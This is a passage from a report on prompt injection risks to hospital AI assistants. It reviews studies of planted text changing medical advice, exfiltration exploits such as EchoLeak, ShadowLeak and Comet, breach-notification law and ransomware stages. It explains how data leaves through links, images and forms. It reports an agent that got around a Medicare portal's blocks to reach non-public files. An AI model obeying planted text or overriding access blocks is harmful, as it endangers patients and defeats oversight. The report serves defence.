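| 3%, roughly the rate for most models on plain text | 95% | 0.24 |

A model would have to obey no more than about one planted instruction in 10,000 to keep its chance of obeying at least one below 1% over 100 exposures. Astra's rate is about 20 times that. But even a model with the 3% rate would rarely obey one during random browsing, because planted pages are so rare.

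The second estimate doesn't hold for a targeted attack, because the attacker doesn't wait for the assistant to come across a page by chance. Zhang and colleagues altered pages that research agents often retrieved. If an attacker did something similar to a page that hospital assistants regularly open for questions about warfarin, 100 pharmacists could produce 100 exposures from that one page, while the average for the whole web would barely change.

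Both estimates also assume that the chance of obeying stays the same. The 0.6% is based on only five successes, so the true rate for the same instructions could easily be 0.2% or 1.5%. An attacker who had practised on the right model could do much better than either.

The 45% figure also depends on exposures being independent, which the Opus 4.6 results make doubtful. If 100 assistants run on the same model and read the same page for similar questions, they may nearly all resist or nearly all obey. If all 100 responded identically, the chance of any failure would be 0.6%, but a failure would affect every assistant. The expected number of obeyed instructions is 0.6 either way, but a hospital would face a very different incident if 100 assistants were misled instead of one.

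## Planted text and medical advice

An attacker can harm a patient without stealing or encrypting anything. If a planted web page changes an AI assistant's answer about an antifungal, the patient may take the wrong dose. This can happen even if the assistant can only search the web and answer questions, with no access to email or health records.

### Thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested whether planted text could make commercial models recommend dangerous treatments. They wrote 12 scenarios, each a six-turn conversation between a patient and a model. The model gave its main recommendation at the fourth turn, and the patient then asked whether it was safe.

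The researchers used three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each scenario three times per model with planted text and three times without, for 216 conversations. Five clinicians sorted the scenarios into three levels of harm. In the milder scenarios, the planted text used the patient's details to argue for red ginseng or an opioid. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines.

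| Harm level | Example | Unsafe recommendations with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Red ginseng for diabetes | 27 of 27 |
| High | Oxycodone for a severe cough | 33 of 36 |
| Extremely high | Thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy | 42 of 45 |

The published results swap the last two counts, apparently by mistake, since the study lists four high-harm scenarios and five extremely harmful ones, with nine runs of each. The difference is too small to matter. Overall, the models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without planted text. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which always refused to recommend thalidomide.

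Asking about safety protected the patient only to a limited extent. The unsafe advice was still present at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%). It persisted in more than 80% of conversations with the OpenAI and Google models and in 39% of those with Claude.

In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on the three companies' flagship models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five of five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. None of the models recommended it without the planted text. Five runs is a very small sample, and a model that failed only half the time could still fail all five by chance. All three companies have since released newer models. But the result shows that the weakness was not confined to small, cheap models.

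### What someone with only a web page could do

The researchers inserted the text in ways that a web page's author could not. In the main experiment, software added it to the patient's message at the third turn. In the flagship test, code that imitated malicious browser software put it in front of the patient's first message. Either way, the model received it as the patient's own words. To do the same, a real attacker would need a malicious browser extension or control of some other software between the patient and the model.

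Developers train models to give the user's words priority over text from a web page, so the 94.4% is not an estimate of how often a planted page would succeed. The invented meta-analyses apply more directly to web pages, because anyone can publish one online and a model may accept it as evidence.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, also gave the attacker control of the prompt, so their results apply better to a compromised product than to a compromised web page. With malicious instructions, GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 6% of patient notes, down from 88%, and a dangerous drug combination for 61%, up from 1%.

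*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a benchmark of 9,697 medical cases. In 644 of them the attack is in the user's question, and in 582 it is in a retrieved document, such as a fake guideline update. The rest are harmless or borderline questions. Another language model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted grades of 3 and 4 as severe.

The researchers tested 13 open models. Without added defences, attacks in the question led to severe harm in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, and attacks in a document did so in 2% to 64%. For Qwen 2.5 72B, a large general-purpose model, the rates were 66% for questions and 8% for documents. Attacks in a document still led to answers with at least moderate harm in 53% to 92% of cases.

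Some of this gap may come from the cases, because the researchers built the two groups from different sets of questions. The absolute rates are probably too high, because more than a quarter of the grader's outputs were unusable and the researchers counted them as unsafe. They also gave the models the poisoned document directly, so the rates don't account for the difficulty of getting it retrieved.

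In this benchmark, the four models with the most severe harm from documents had all received extra medical training, which hospitals might expect to make a model safer.

### Instructions hidden in cancer images

An attacker can also put instructions into a medical image. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. They told the models to report that the organ looked healthy. They put this instruction in the typed prompt, in the image or in the image before it, sometimes in tiny or very faint letters. They carried out 594 attacks on four models.

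| Model | Missed the cancer without planted text | Missed it with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint letters worked about as well as obvious ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the Claude models. The researchers also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly benefited. The ethical prompt cut the success rate of attacks on it from 65% to 28%.

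These models date from 2024, and their miss rates are weak evidence about current ones. Even without an attack, two of the four missed more than a third of the cancers. The attacker would also need access to the patient's image, for example at an outside imaging centre, and someone who only writes a web page does not have that access.

*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest follow-up. It used 50 hospital discharge letters and 19 medical images, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, so it doesn't update the figures for commercial products. One kind of planted text told the model to leave out the patient's disease. One version of this was a "style guide" in the middle of the letter that called for a reassuring tone. Another kind told the model to recommend nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. Gemma never recommended nifedipine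 without the planted text. With it, Gemma recommended the drug for 35 or 50 of the 50 letters, depending on the wording, and for 18 or 9 of the 19 images.

### Medical answers drawn from the web

Researchers have to publish a page or simulate a search to see the effect of that page on its own. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published 56 pages on the live web, each with an invented claim, on subjects such as health, business, law, politics and technology. They chose "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable material, and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims.

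The planted content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers, even though only one page supported each claim. The figure was 42% for sites that the researchers had made easier for search engines to find. Only 27% of the answers that used or cited the content included a warning. Phrasing the questions sceptically made little difference.

An appearance is weaker than an endorsement, and the questions already contained the invented terms or claims. For ethical reasons, the researchers also avoided medical claims that could hurt someone who found the page. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot would pass on a dangerous dose, but it does suggest that the pharmacist's question is riskier than it looks. There are many reliable pages about warfarin, but a drug launched this year may have little written about it beyond its official label, so a planted page about combining the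 two would have few competitors.

Chen, Ren and colleagues tested attacks in simulated searches on four subjects, including health. Across all the attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product or service, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 31% of the time. On Gemini, hidden commands succeeded in 2.3% of cases, and false statements hidden in the same places succeeded in 18.2%. When fake sources of different types appeared to agree independently, the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 77% with three. Repeating the same source made almost no difference.

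A hoax showed the same weakness outside the laboratory. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly linked to computer screens. Futurism reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity presented the disease as real, even though the team's fake papers referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*. In 2026, ChatGPT said the disease was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later. The papers contained no planted instruction, so this was misinformation rather than prompt injection.

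Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, measured how easily a false medical statement changes a model's answers. They took 10,932 questions with known answers and added a sentence supporting a wrong answer to each. Average accuracy across 11 model set-ups, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 71% to 38%. The models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers.

The models dropped 69.5% of their correct answers when the planted sentence sounded like a guideline or hospital document, compared with 18.5% when it sounded like a patient's belief. False thresholds and reference values, the category most similar to a wrong dose, succeeded 61% of the time.

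These sentences came with the question, not from a web page. When the researchers let Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web on one difficult set of questions, the false sentence's success rate fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved less and still failed 41% of the time. Web access can therefore put patients at risk, but it can also protect them if reliable pages exist and the model can recognise them.

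### Teams of models and clinical agents

Some medical systems have several models discuss a case before deciding. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested two such systems by adding to the record a passage that argued for a wrong answer. Discussion did not reliably protect against the attack. In one system running on Llama 3.3, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases, compared with 52% for a single model. All the models read the same planted passage, so they often agreed on the wrong answer.

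Existing defences could stop passages that gave the model an order, but they did worse against a note claiming that a team of specialists had reached a consensus. Even with the best defence for that attack, the note succeeded in 31% or 44% of cases, depending on the model. But when the researchers asked the same model to check each passage separately against the patient's symptoms and test results, it rejected 84% to 89% of the passages that had misled it.

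They turned this into a defence. After the system reaches a decision, a model separates the patient's findings from the clinical judgments in the record. If any judgment supports the decision, the model checks every judgment against the findings, and the software deletes those that fail. The system then decides again. The attack success rate fell to 4–7% on one set of exam questions. On the poisoned documents from *MPIB*, the rate of harmful answers fell less, from 27–33% to 12–20%.

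Agents that use tools to order tests or make diagnoses bring further risks. *SecPO* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to question a simulated patient and request tests. The description of one tool contained an attacker's instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. A model trained to resist injection obeyed and diagnosed inflammation of the rectum, while a model trained with the SecPO method correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids. In another task, the injected instruction was to order an unnecessary and expensive test. A tool's supplier can change its description, but someone who writes a web page normally cannot.

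### The pharmacist's question, worked twice

Suppose the new antifungal's official label gives a dose of 200 mg a day. The label also warns that the drug strengthens warfarin's effect, so staff should check the patient's clotting within a few days. The assistant retrieves this label and one planted page.

In the first case, the planted page gives the dose as 400 mg. It looks like a clinical guideline and contains no instruction to AI systems. If the assistant trusts the page, the pharmacist gets a wrong answer that is clear and has a citation. In the second case, the page gives the correct dose but also contains an instruction to AI systems to leave out any warning about bleeding. If the assistant obeys, every sentence in its answer is true, but the pharmacist doesn't learn that the patient needs a blood test.

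| Safeguard | False dose | Order to omit the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Training or filters against planted instructions | No, the page gives no order | Usually |
| Allowing only known sites | Yes, unless someone alters a listed site | Yes, with the same exception |
| Comparing the page with other sources | Often, unless several planted pages agree | Not if the model has obeyed the order |
| Checking clinical claims in a separate step | Sometimes | Uncertain |
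| Ordinary software that checks doses and interactions | Yes, if it covers the new drug | Yes, if it covers the new drug |
| The pharmacist reading the answer | Possibly | Unlikely |
| The pharmacist reading the official label | Yes | Yes |

The defences in the previous section mostly work on the second page. They would probably stop a crude order, and Chen, Ren and colleagues found that hidden commands almost never succeeded. The first page is harder to stop because the assistant is supposed to take doses from web pages. The official label helps here. In *MedMisBench*, false sentences succeeded 18.7% of the time when the models also saw a true statement supporting the right answer, and 51.5% when they did not.

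A separate check like the one Sakib and colleagues designed could fail in both cases. It relies on the patient's findings and the model's medical knowledge, and neither gives the correct dose of a drug released after the model was trained. The order to omit a warning might not trigger the check at all, because the check starts only when a judgment in the text appears to support the decision.

Ordinary dose and interaction software is useful because it checks the prescription against a maintained database without relying on the assistant's answer. But it can also fail for new drugs, which may not be in the database yet. Reading the official label works for both new and established drugs, but it takes the time that asking the assistant was meant to save.

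### Would a clinician notice?

Hospitals often rely on a professional to catch the assistant's mistakes, which is reasonable for some errors. Few doctors would prescribe thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy because a chatbot suggested it. The most alarming result in the 2025 study is therefore probably among the least dangerous to a patient with a doctor, but a patient using a chatbot alone has no such protection.

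Omissions are much harder to spot than planted recommendations. Hauke and colleagues had two physicians, one of them a board-certified specialist, read a sample of 234 answers for signs of manipulation. When the planted text was an instruction to leave out a disease, the physicians flagged almost none of the answers. They flagged 87% or 74% of the nifedipine recommendations for images, depending on the type of attack. Some answers revealed the manipulation by citing an "institutional prescribing note", which a careful reader could question.

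Two physicians are a small sample, and their task differed from ordinary practice. They were looking for manipulation, which should have made them more alert than a busy pharmacist. But they did the same task as a software judge that saw only the answers, so they probably could not compare each answer with the original letter. A doctor who had read the letter would be more likely to notice a missing tumour, but doctors use summaries largely to avoid reading the whole letter.

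The same experiment tested a way to find what the answer leaves out. A second model translated Gemma's internal activity into ordinary language, and a software judge checked the translation. For the letters with a missing disease, the judge flagged 45 or 49 out of 50 from the translations, depending on the wording of the attack, but only one or two from the answers. The subtlest nifedipine attack succeeded with all 50 letters, and the judge flagged only seven of them from the translations and none from the answers. Like the role probe described earlier, the method needs access to the model's internals.

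Professionals can miss false statements too. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the hoax papers as genuine in a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their article. One case can't show how often this happens, but the researchers had more time to check their sources than a pharmacist has with a patient waiting.

*MedMisBench* includes a harm review in which a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers assessed 89 answers that models gave after reading a false statement. The panel judged 34 of them to be wrong and potentially seriously harmful. The reviewers had the correct answer and the planted sentence in front of them, so the review measured how dangerous the errors were, not whether anyone would have caught them.

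A pharmacist who knows that many antifungals strengthen warfarin's effect would probably ask why the answer doesn't mention bleeding. But pharmacists are most likely to ask the assistant about drugs they know little about, which is when they are least able to notice such an omission.

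## From an obeyed instruction to a breach of patient data

To corrupt a pharmacist's answer, an attacker needs only a page that the assistant reads. To steal a patient's data, the attacker needs an assistant that can also reach the data and send it somewhere. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that are dangerous in combination:

- The model has access to private data.
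- It reads text that an attacker could have written.
- It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

The pharmacist's assistant meets all three conditions because it reads the health record, opens web pages and can email people outside the hospital. If a page about the antifungal contains an instruction to email the medication list to a stranger, only the model's training and any added filters can stop the assistant from sending it. Attackers can't trick the newest models as easily as Willison thinks, but none of these models resists every attempt.

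### Taking one condition away

If the hospital disconnects the assistant from the health record, the assistant may still follow the page's instructions, but it has no medication list to send. The pharmacist can undo this protection by typing the patient's name and drugs into the question.

The hospital could instead disconnect the assistant from the web and keep its access to the patient record and the email tool. An attacker could then no longer reach the assistant through a web page but could still do so through a referral letter, so the hospital would also have to keep outside documents away from it.

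The remaining option is to keep the assistant's access to the patient record and the web but block every way of sending data out. The assistant might then obey the injected instruction without any data leaving the hospital. The pharmacist could still get a wrong answer, because the instruction could also change the assistant's advice.

This last option is the hardest to get right because web access can also be used to send data out. To open a page, the assistant's software sends a request to a server, and that request can contain data. An assistant that can read the record and open any web address therefore meets all three conditions, even if it has no email tool.

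The conditions can also come from separate tools. Willison warns about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers. A hospital that approves each tool separately could complete the trifecta without noticing. A single tool can also meet all the conditions, as in Willison's example of GitHub's official connector, which could read public posts by strangers, open private code and publish changes that anyone could see.

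### Ways out of the system

**Links and images** can carry data in their addresses. A web address names a server, but it can also contain other text, such as the search terms in the address of a search results page. An attacker can plant an instruction telling the model to add patient data to an address on the attacker's server. When a browser opens that address, the server receives the data. The user has to click a link to open it, but many chat windows load images automatically, and the user sees at most a broken picture.

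**Page requests** do the same without the user's browser, because an agent can open the address itself. The address restriction in Anthropic's web fetch tool limits this, because the model can't make up an address that contains a medication list. An attacker could still offer the model several links and see which one it opens, but each choice would reveal very little.

**Messages**, including emails, chat messages and public comments, can hold a lot of data and need no special server. But they are easier to control than most other routes, because the hospital can require a person to approve each one, and a copy usually stays in the sender's account.

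Any agent that can type into a web page can leak patient data through **forms**. The attacker puts a form on a page they control and collects whatever the agent submits. Hospitals would find it hard to forbid these agents from filling in forms, since that is one of the main reasons to use them.

**Further searches** are different because the query goes to a search company, where the attacker normally can't read it. A query containing a patient's name and drugs is a poor way to steal data, but it still gives the information to a company that may have no right to it.

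How much data an attacker gets depends on the channel and on what the assistant can access. A single web address can hold a medication list, but sending thousands of records would take many requests or an attached file. An assistant that can open only the current patient's record can expose only that patient's data, whatever the channel.

According to Willison, AI companies promptly fixed almost all of the attacks he lists, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. The model might still obey the planted text, but it can no longer send the data out by that route. A hospital that builds an assistant from several suppliers' tools can't count on such a fix, because no single supplier controls all the channels.

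### What memory adds

Many assistants save notes or past conversations and put them back into the context window later. This weakens the defence of using the web and the health record only in separate sessions.

Suppose the pharmacist asks a general question about the antifungal on Monday, with the health record disconnected. A planted page gets the assistant to save a note telling it to send medication lists to a certain address. On Thursday, the pharmacist opens a patient's record with the web disconnected but email available. The assistant loads Monday's note, and all three conditions now hold, though neither session would have met them all on its own. The mock assistant that Greshake and colleagues built carried out the key step when it followed a saved instruction after a reset.

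Memory also exposes old data to new attacks. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which planted web text extracted earlier conversations between users and an agent. They recommend keeping each user's memory separate, particularly in chatbots for patients. That would stop one patient's chatbot from revealing another patient's conversations. It would help less with the pharmacist's assistant, because one pharmacist's history may cover dozens of patients.

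Persistent notes also make an attack harder to investigate. By Thursday the attacker may have removed the instruction from the page, and nothing in that day's browsing would explain why the assistant sent the email. The hospital would need a record of when the assistant saved each note and what it had been reading.

### Comet: a comment that exposed a login code

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that a Reddit comment could make Comet hand over access to a user's account. They work for Brave, which was developing a competing agent.

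The attack required a user to be logged in to Gmail and to ask Comet to summarise a Reddit page. One comment on the page contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it. Comet followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and started a new login, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. It then opened Gmail, read the code and posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Anyone who saw the reply in time could have taken over the Perplexity account.

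The same-origin policy, a long-standing browser rule, stops code on one website from reading data on another. It did not protect the user here because the comment contained no code and Comet opened each site itself, with the user's own access. A nurse using such a browser while logged in to a web-based health record would face the same problem if the agent could open the record.

Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity released a fix two days later, but a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. The flaw seemed to be fixed by 13 August, a week before publication, but tests after publication showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* describes a variant Brave found that October, in which Comet followed instructions written in almost invisible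 text in screenshots. A filter that searched only the text of a page would have missed them.

### EchoLeak: an email and a picture

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and files. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains the attack in detail.

The attacker only had to send one email to an employee who used Copilot. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with genuine documents. The email contained an instruction to find sensitive information and put it in the address of an image. The attack used an image to send the information out because Copilot had no tool for sending email.

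Microsoft had several safeguards, and the attack got past all of them:

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The email read like an ordinary request to a colleague |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| The need for a user to click | The chat window loaded images automatically |
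| A list of sites that may supply images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched the attacker's address |

Only the classifier dealt with the instruction itself. The other three safeguards were meant to keep data from getting out, and a stricter version of any one of them might have done so. For example, if the chat window had blocked outside images, the attacker would have needed a user to click a link.

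The email also contained a request not to mention it in the answer, so an employee would have seen a normal reply, possibly with a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything, and announced the flaw in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5. Both ratings measure how bad an attack could be, not how many people the flaw affected.

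Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". This claim is doubtful, because Willison lists 14 earlier products with this type of weakness, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. "Real-world" in their paper's title refers to the product, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

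### ShadowLeak: a leak from OpenAI's own servers

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a similar attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Radware, a security company, uses its account of the attack to promote a product for protecting agents.

For the attack to work, the user had to connect Deep Research to Gmail, allow it to browse the web and ask it to research their recent emails. One of those emails came from the attacker and contained hidden instructions. Following them, Deep Research found an employee's name and address in another email, added them to a URL and opened it. The employee was fictional, but the attack would have worked the same way with real details.

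Radware's first attempts failed, so a single test of the first email would have suggested that Deep Research was safe. The agent refused direct requests to send personal data, and it sometimes searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it. The researchers studied the agent's displayed reasoning and revised the email until the attack worked every time in repeated tests, although Radware does not say how many it ran. The final email claimed official authority and had the agent encode the data, so that the software making the request received a meaningless string instead of a name.

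With EchoLeak, the data left through the user's chat window, where a hospital might have noticed or blocked the request. But Deep Research opened the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so a hospital's firewall and the security software on its computers would have detected only a member of staff using ChatGPT. If an AI company also runs the pharmacist's browsing tool on its own servers, the hospital depends on that company to block such requests or at least record them.

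Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware argues that the same method would work through other connected services, such as shared files and calendars, but it demonstrated the attack only with Gmail.

### Tabstack: a web page and a form

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both began with an email. Brave's 2026 test of Mozilla's Tabstack, described earlier, is closer to the pharmacist's situation because the instructions were on a web page and the agent submitted the data through a form. The conversation it submitted had no value to anyone, but the pharmacist's would have included the medication list.

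The agent's reasoning log shows no sign that it noticed a conflict. The agent recorded the hidden text as directions for finding the summary and then followed them in order. A hospital that monitored such logs for signs of suspicion would have found none. Tabstack had an optional setting that let developers restrict the agent's behaviour by writing rules in ordinary language, but it was off by default. Brave checked that Mozilla's fix worked.

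A web page could also lead to the theft of passwords. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes how the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this in 2025 on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The researchers hid instructions in tiny type on a page that looked like a technical guide. The tool collected login details and code from the user's files, then sent them out by opening a malicious website. Hospital IT staff who use such tools to connect clinical systems may have more valuable passwords in their files than the pharmacist does.

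### Three leaks without a planted instruction

Health organisations have also had AI-related leaks that involved no attacker. These cases help show what the trifecta does and doesn't explain.

| Case | Data | Planted text | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario hospital, 2024 | Details of seven patients | None | An automatic email |
| Johns Hopkins Bayview, 2026 | A spreadsheet on 3,182 patients | None | An employee's upload |
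| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Statistics and program files | None reported | An agent broke in from outside |

In the Ontario case, the Otter transcription agent emailed a summary of a hospital meeting to 65 people. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) dates the meeting of liver specialists to 23 September 2024. DWW's *An Otter disaster*, a commentary on the case, traces the breach to two mistakes. A doctor had used a personal email address for work meetings, against hospital policy, and nobody removed that address from a recurring invitation after the doctor left in 2023. A year later, the doctor opened an Otter account with the same address, and the agent joined the next meeting in the calendar. Mondaq's *When AI goes rogue* reports that the summary contained patients' names, diagnoses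 and treatment.

Otter's agent worked as designed, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented the breach, but an up-to-date invitation list would have.

The breach at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore had an even simpler cause. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, reports that an employee uploaded patient data to an AI tool that the hospital had not approved. Colon (2026), in *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*, also attributes the breach to the employee. *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026) is more detailed, but warrants more caution because it comes from a small news site. By its account, the uploaded spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026 and included names, record numbers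 and medications, but not Social Security numbers. The hospital had the employee delete the file and the conversation, and asked the AI company to delete its copy.

The tool had no connection to the hospital's records, and the employee supplied the data by hand. Technical limits on an approved assistant would not have stopped this, and very strict limits could encourage staff to use other tools.

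In the Australian case, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI researchers asked an internal model on 18 June 2026 to research public spending on medicines. A government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked the model's requests. The model got around the blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to the server. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, but government documents support the June date.

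Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes those documents, which a minister released in November. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Before turning to the portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body. OpenAI told the government that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read patient-level records. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describes the data as aggregate statistics. The prime minister was more careful, saying that investigations were continuing.

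No account of the incident mentions a planted instruction. The Australian model had a legitimate task and broke rules to complete it, obtaining access that nobody had given it. This calls into question the trifecta's assumption that a model not given access to private data can't leak any. To keep an agent out of the health record, a hospital therefore can't rely on leaving the record off the agent's list of tools. The record system itself has to refuse the agent's requests, as it would any unauthorized user's.

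### When a hospital must report a leak

In the United States, HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule requires a hospital to treat any use or disclosure of patient information that the law does not permit as a breach, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital assesses that probability by considering how sensitive and identifiable the information is, who received it, whether anyone saw it and what the hospital has done to reduce the risk. The rule makes narrow exceptions for some honest mistakes by staff.

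The rule does not apply to properly encrypted information. The encoding in the ShadowLeak attack would not count as encryption, since anyone can reverse it without a key.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach broadly, as a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. If a misled agent changed a patient's warfarin dose in the record, the hospital could have a breach under the GDPR even though no data had left the hospital.

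| Who must notify whom | United States (HIPAA) | European Union (GDPR, original text) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital to regulator | For 500 or more patients, within 60 days of discovery; for fewer, within 60 days after the end of the year | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Hospital to patients | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
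| Hospital to news media | If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state | No separate duty |
| Supplier to hospital | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | Without undue delay |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the regulator only when the risk is high. In the United States, state laws can add their own duties.

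If the pharmacist's assistant emailed one medication list to a stranger, even through no fault of the pharmacist, an American hospital would have to tell the patient within 60 days and include the case in its annual report to the government. A European hospital would normally have to tell its regulator within 72 hours. It would probably have to tell the patient too, because health data is so sensitive.

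After an attack like ShadowLeak, the hospital might not know whether any data had been taken. HIPAA requires the hospital to show that the risk is low, but the evidence may exist only in the AI company's logs. A contract that gives the hospital prompt access to those logs could spare it from having to notify thousands of patients.

The Australian case shows how long such information can take to arrive. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but did not notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. It sent the notice to a public mailbox, where staff found it the next day. No patient-level data appears to have been involved, but a hospital waiting for a supplier's warning could face a similar delay.

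Breaches are also expensive. Diaz (2026), in *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*, reports IBM's estimate for 2026, which makes health care the costliest industry for the thirteenth year. IBM sells security services, and its average is a poor guide to the cost of exposing one medication list or seven patients' diagnoses.

### Has a planted web page caused a breach of patient data?

None of the cases above is a breach of patient data publicly traced to an instruction planted in a web page. The Ontario and Johns Hopkins leaks exposed real patients' data, but neither involved an attacker. The demonstrations used planted text, but researchers carried them out, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes no known victims of EchoLeak or ShadowLeak.

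*The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a secondary account, describes EchoLeak as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration", which conflicts with Microsoft's finding that nobody had used it against customers. A hospital that read only that description would conclude that criminals had already stolen data this way.

The lack of a public case fits the other evidence. Few hospitals appear to run agents in daily work, and very few of the planted instructions found on the web were meant to extract secrets. But a theft might also go unrecognised, because EchoLeak's email included an instruction for Copilot to conceal its source, and ShadowLeak left no trace on the user's network.

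Public breach notices might not reveal the cause either. The US government's list of large health breaches uses broad categories such as "Hacking/IT Incident" and has none for prompt injection. A hospital could report a stolen medication list correctly and on time without learning that the theft began with a web page about an antifungal.

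## From an obeyed instruction to ransomware in a hospital

The pharmacist's assistant could leak a medication list by sending one email. Criminals need control of many of a hospital's computers to encrypt its files, and one obeyed instruction will rarely give them that. A misled agent is more likely to help them at one or two points in a longer attack.

### The stages of a ransomware attack

The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which passes insurance claims between hospitals and insurers, followed a common pattern. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company UnitedHealth, told Congress that criminals used stolen login details on 12 February to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They moved through the company's systems and copied data, then released the ransomware nine days after getting in. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22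 million.

The intruders at Change got in with a stolen password. Intruders often get in another way, such as through a software flaw, and then look for passwords that give them further access. Security specialists therefore treat entry and credential theft as separate stages. The table shows what an agent that obeyed a planted instruction could add to an attack at each stage.

| Stage | What a misled agent could contribute | Permission it would need | Evidence |
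|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Run the intruder's program, or send staff a link from an address they trust | To run programs or send messages | Demonstrated in test systems |
| Stolen credentials | Reveal a password, login code or access key | To read files, mail or settings that contain them | Demonstrated on real products, and observed in a crime against an AI company |
| Spread | Reset a password, create an account or weaken a security setting | Administrator rights | Demonstrated in a security company's test |
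| Theft | Find sensitive data and send it out | Access to the data and a channel out | Demonstrated on real products |
| Encryption | Start the program that encrypts files, or delete backups | To run software on many machines, or to change stored files | Demonstrated in a security company's test |
| Demand | Find the hospital's accounts or insurance policy, so that criminals know how much to ask for | To read business files | Only proposed |

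The evidence is best for stolen credentials and theft, which researchers demonstrated with Comet, EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

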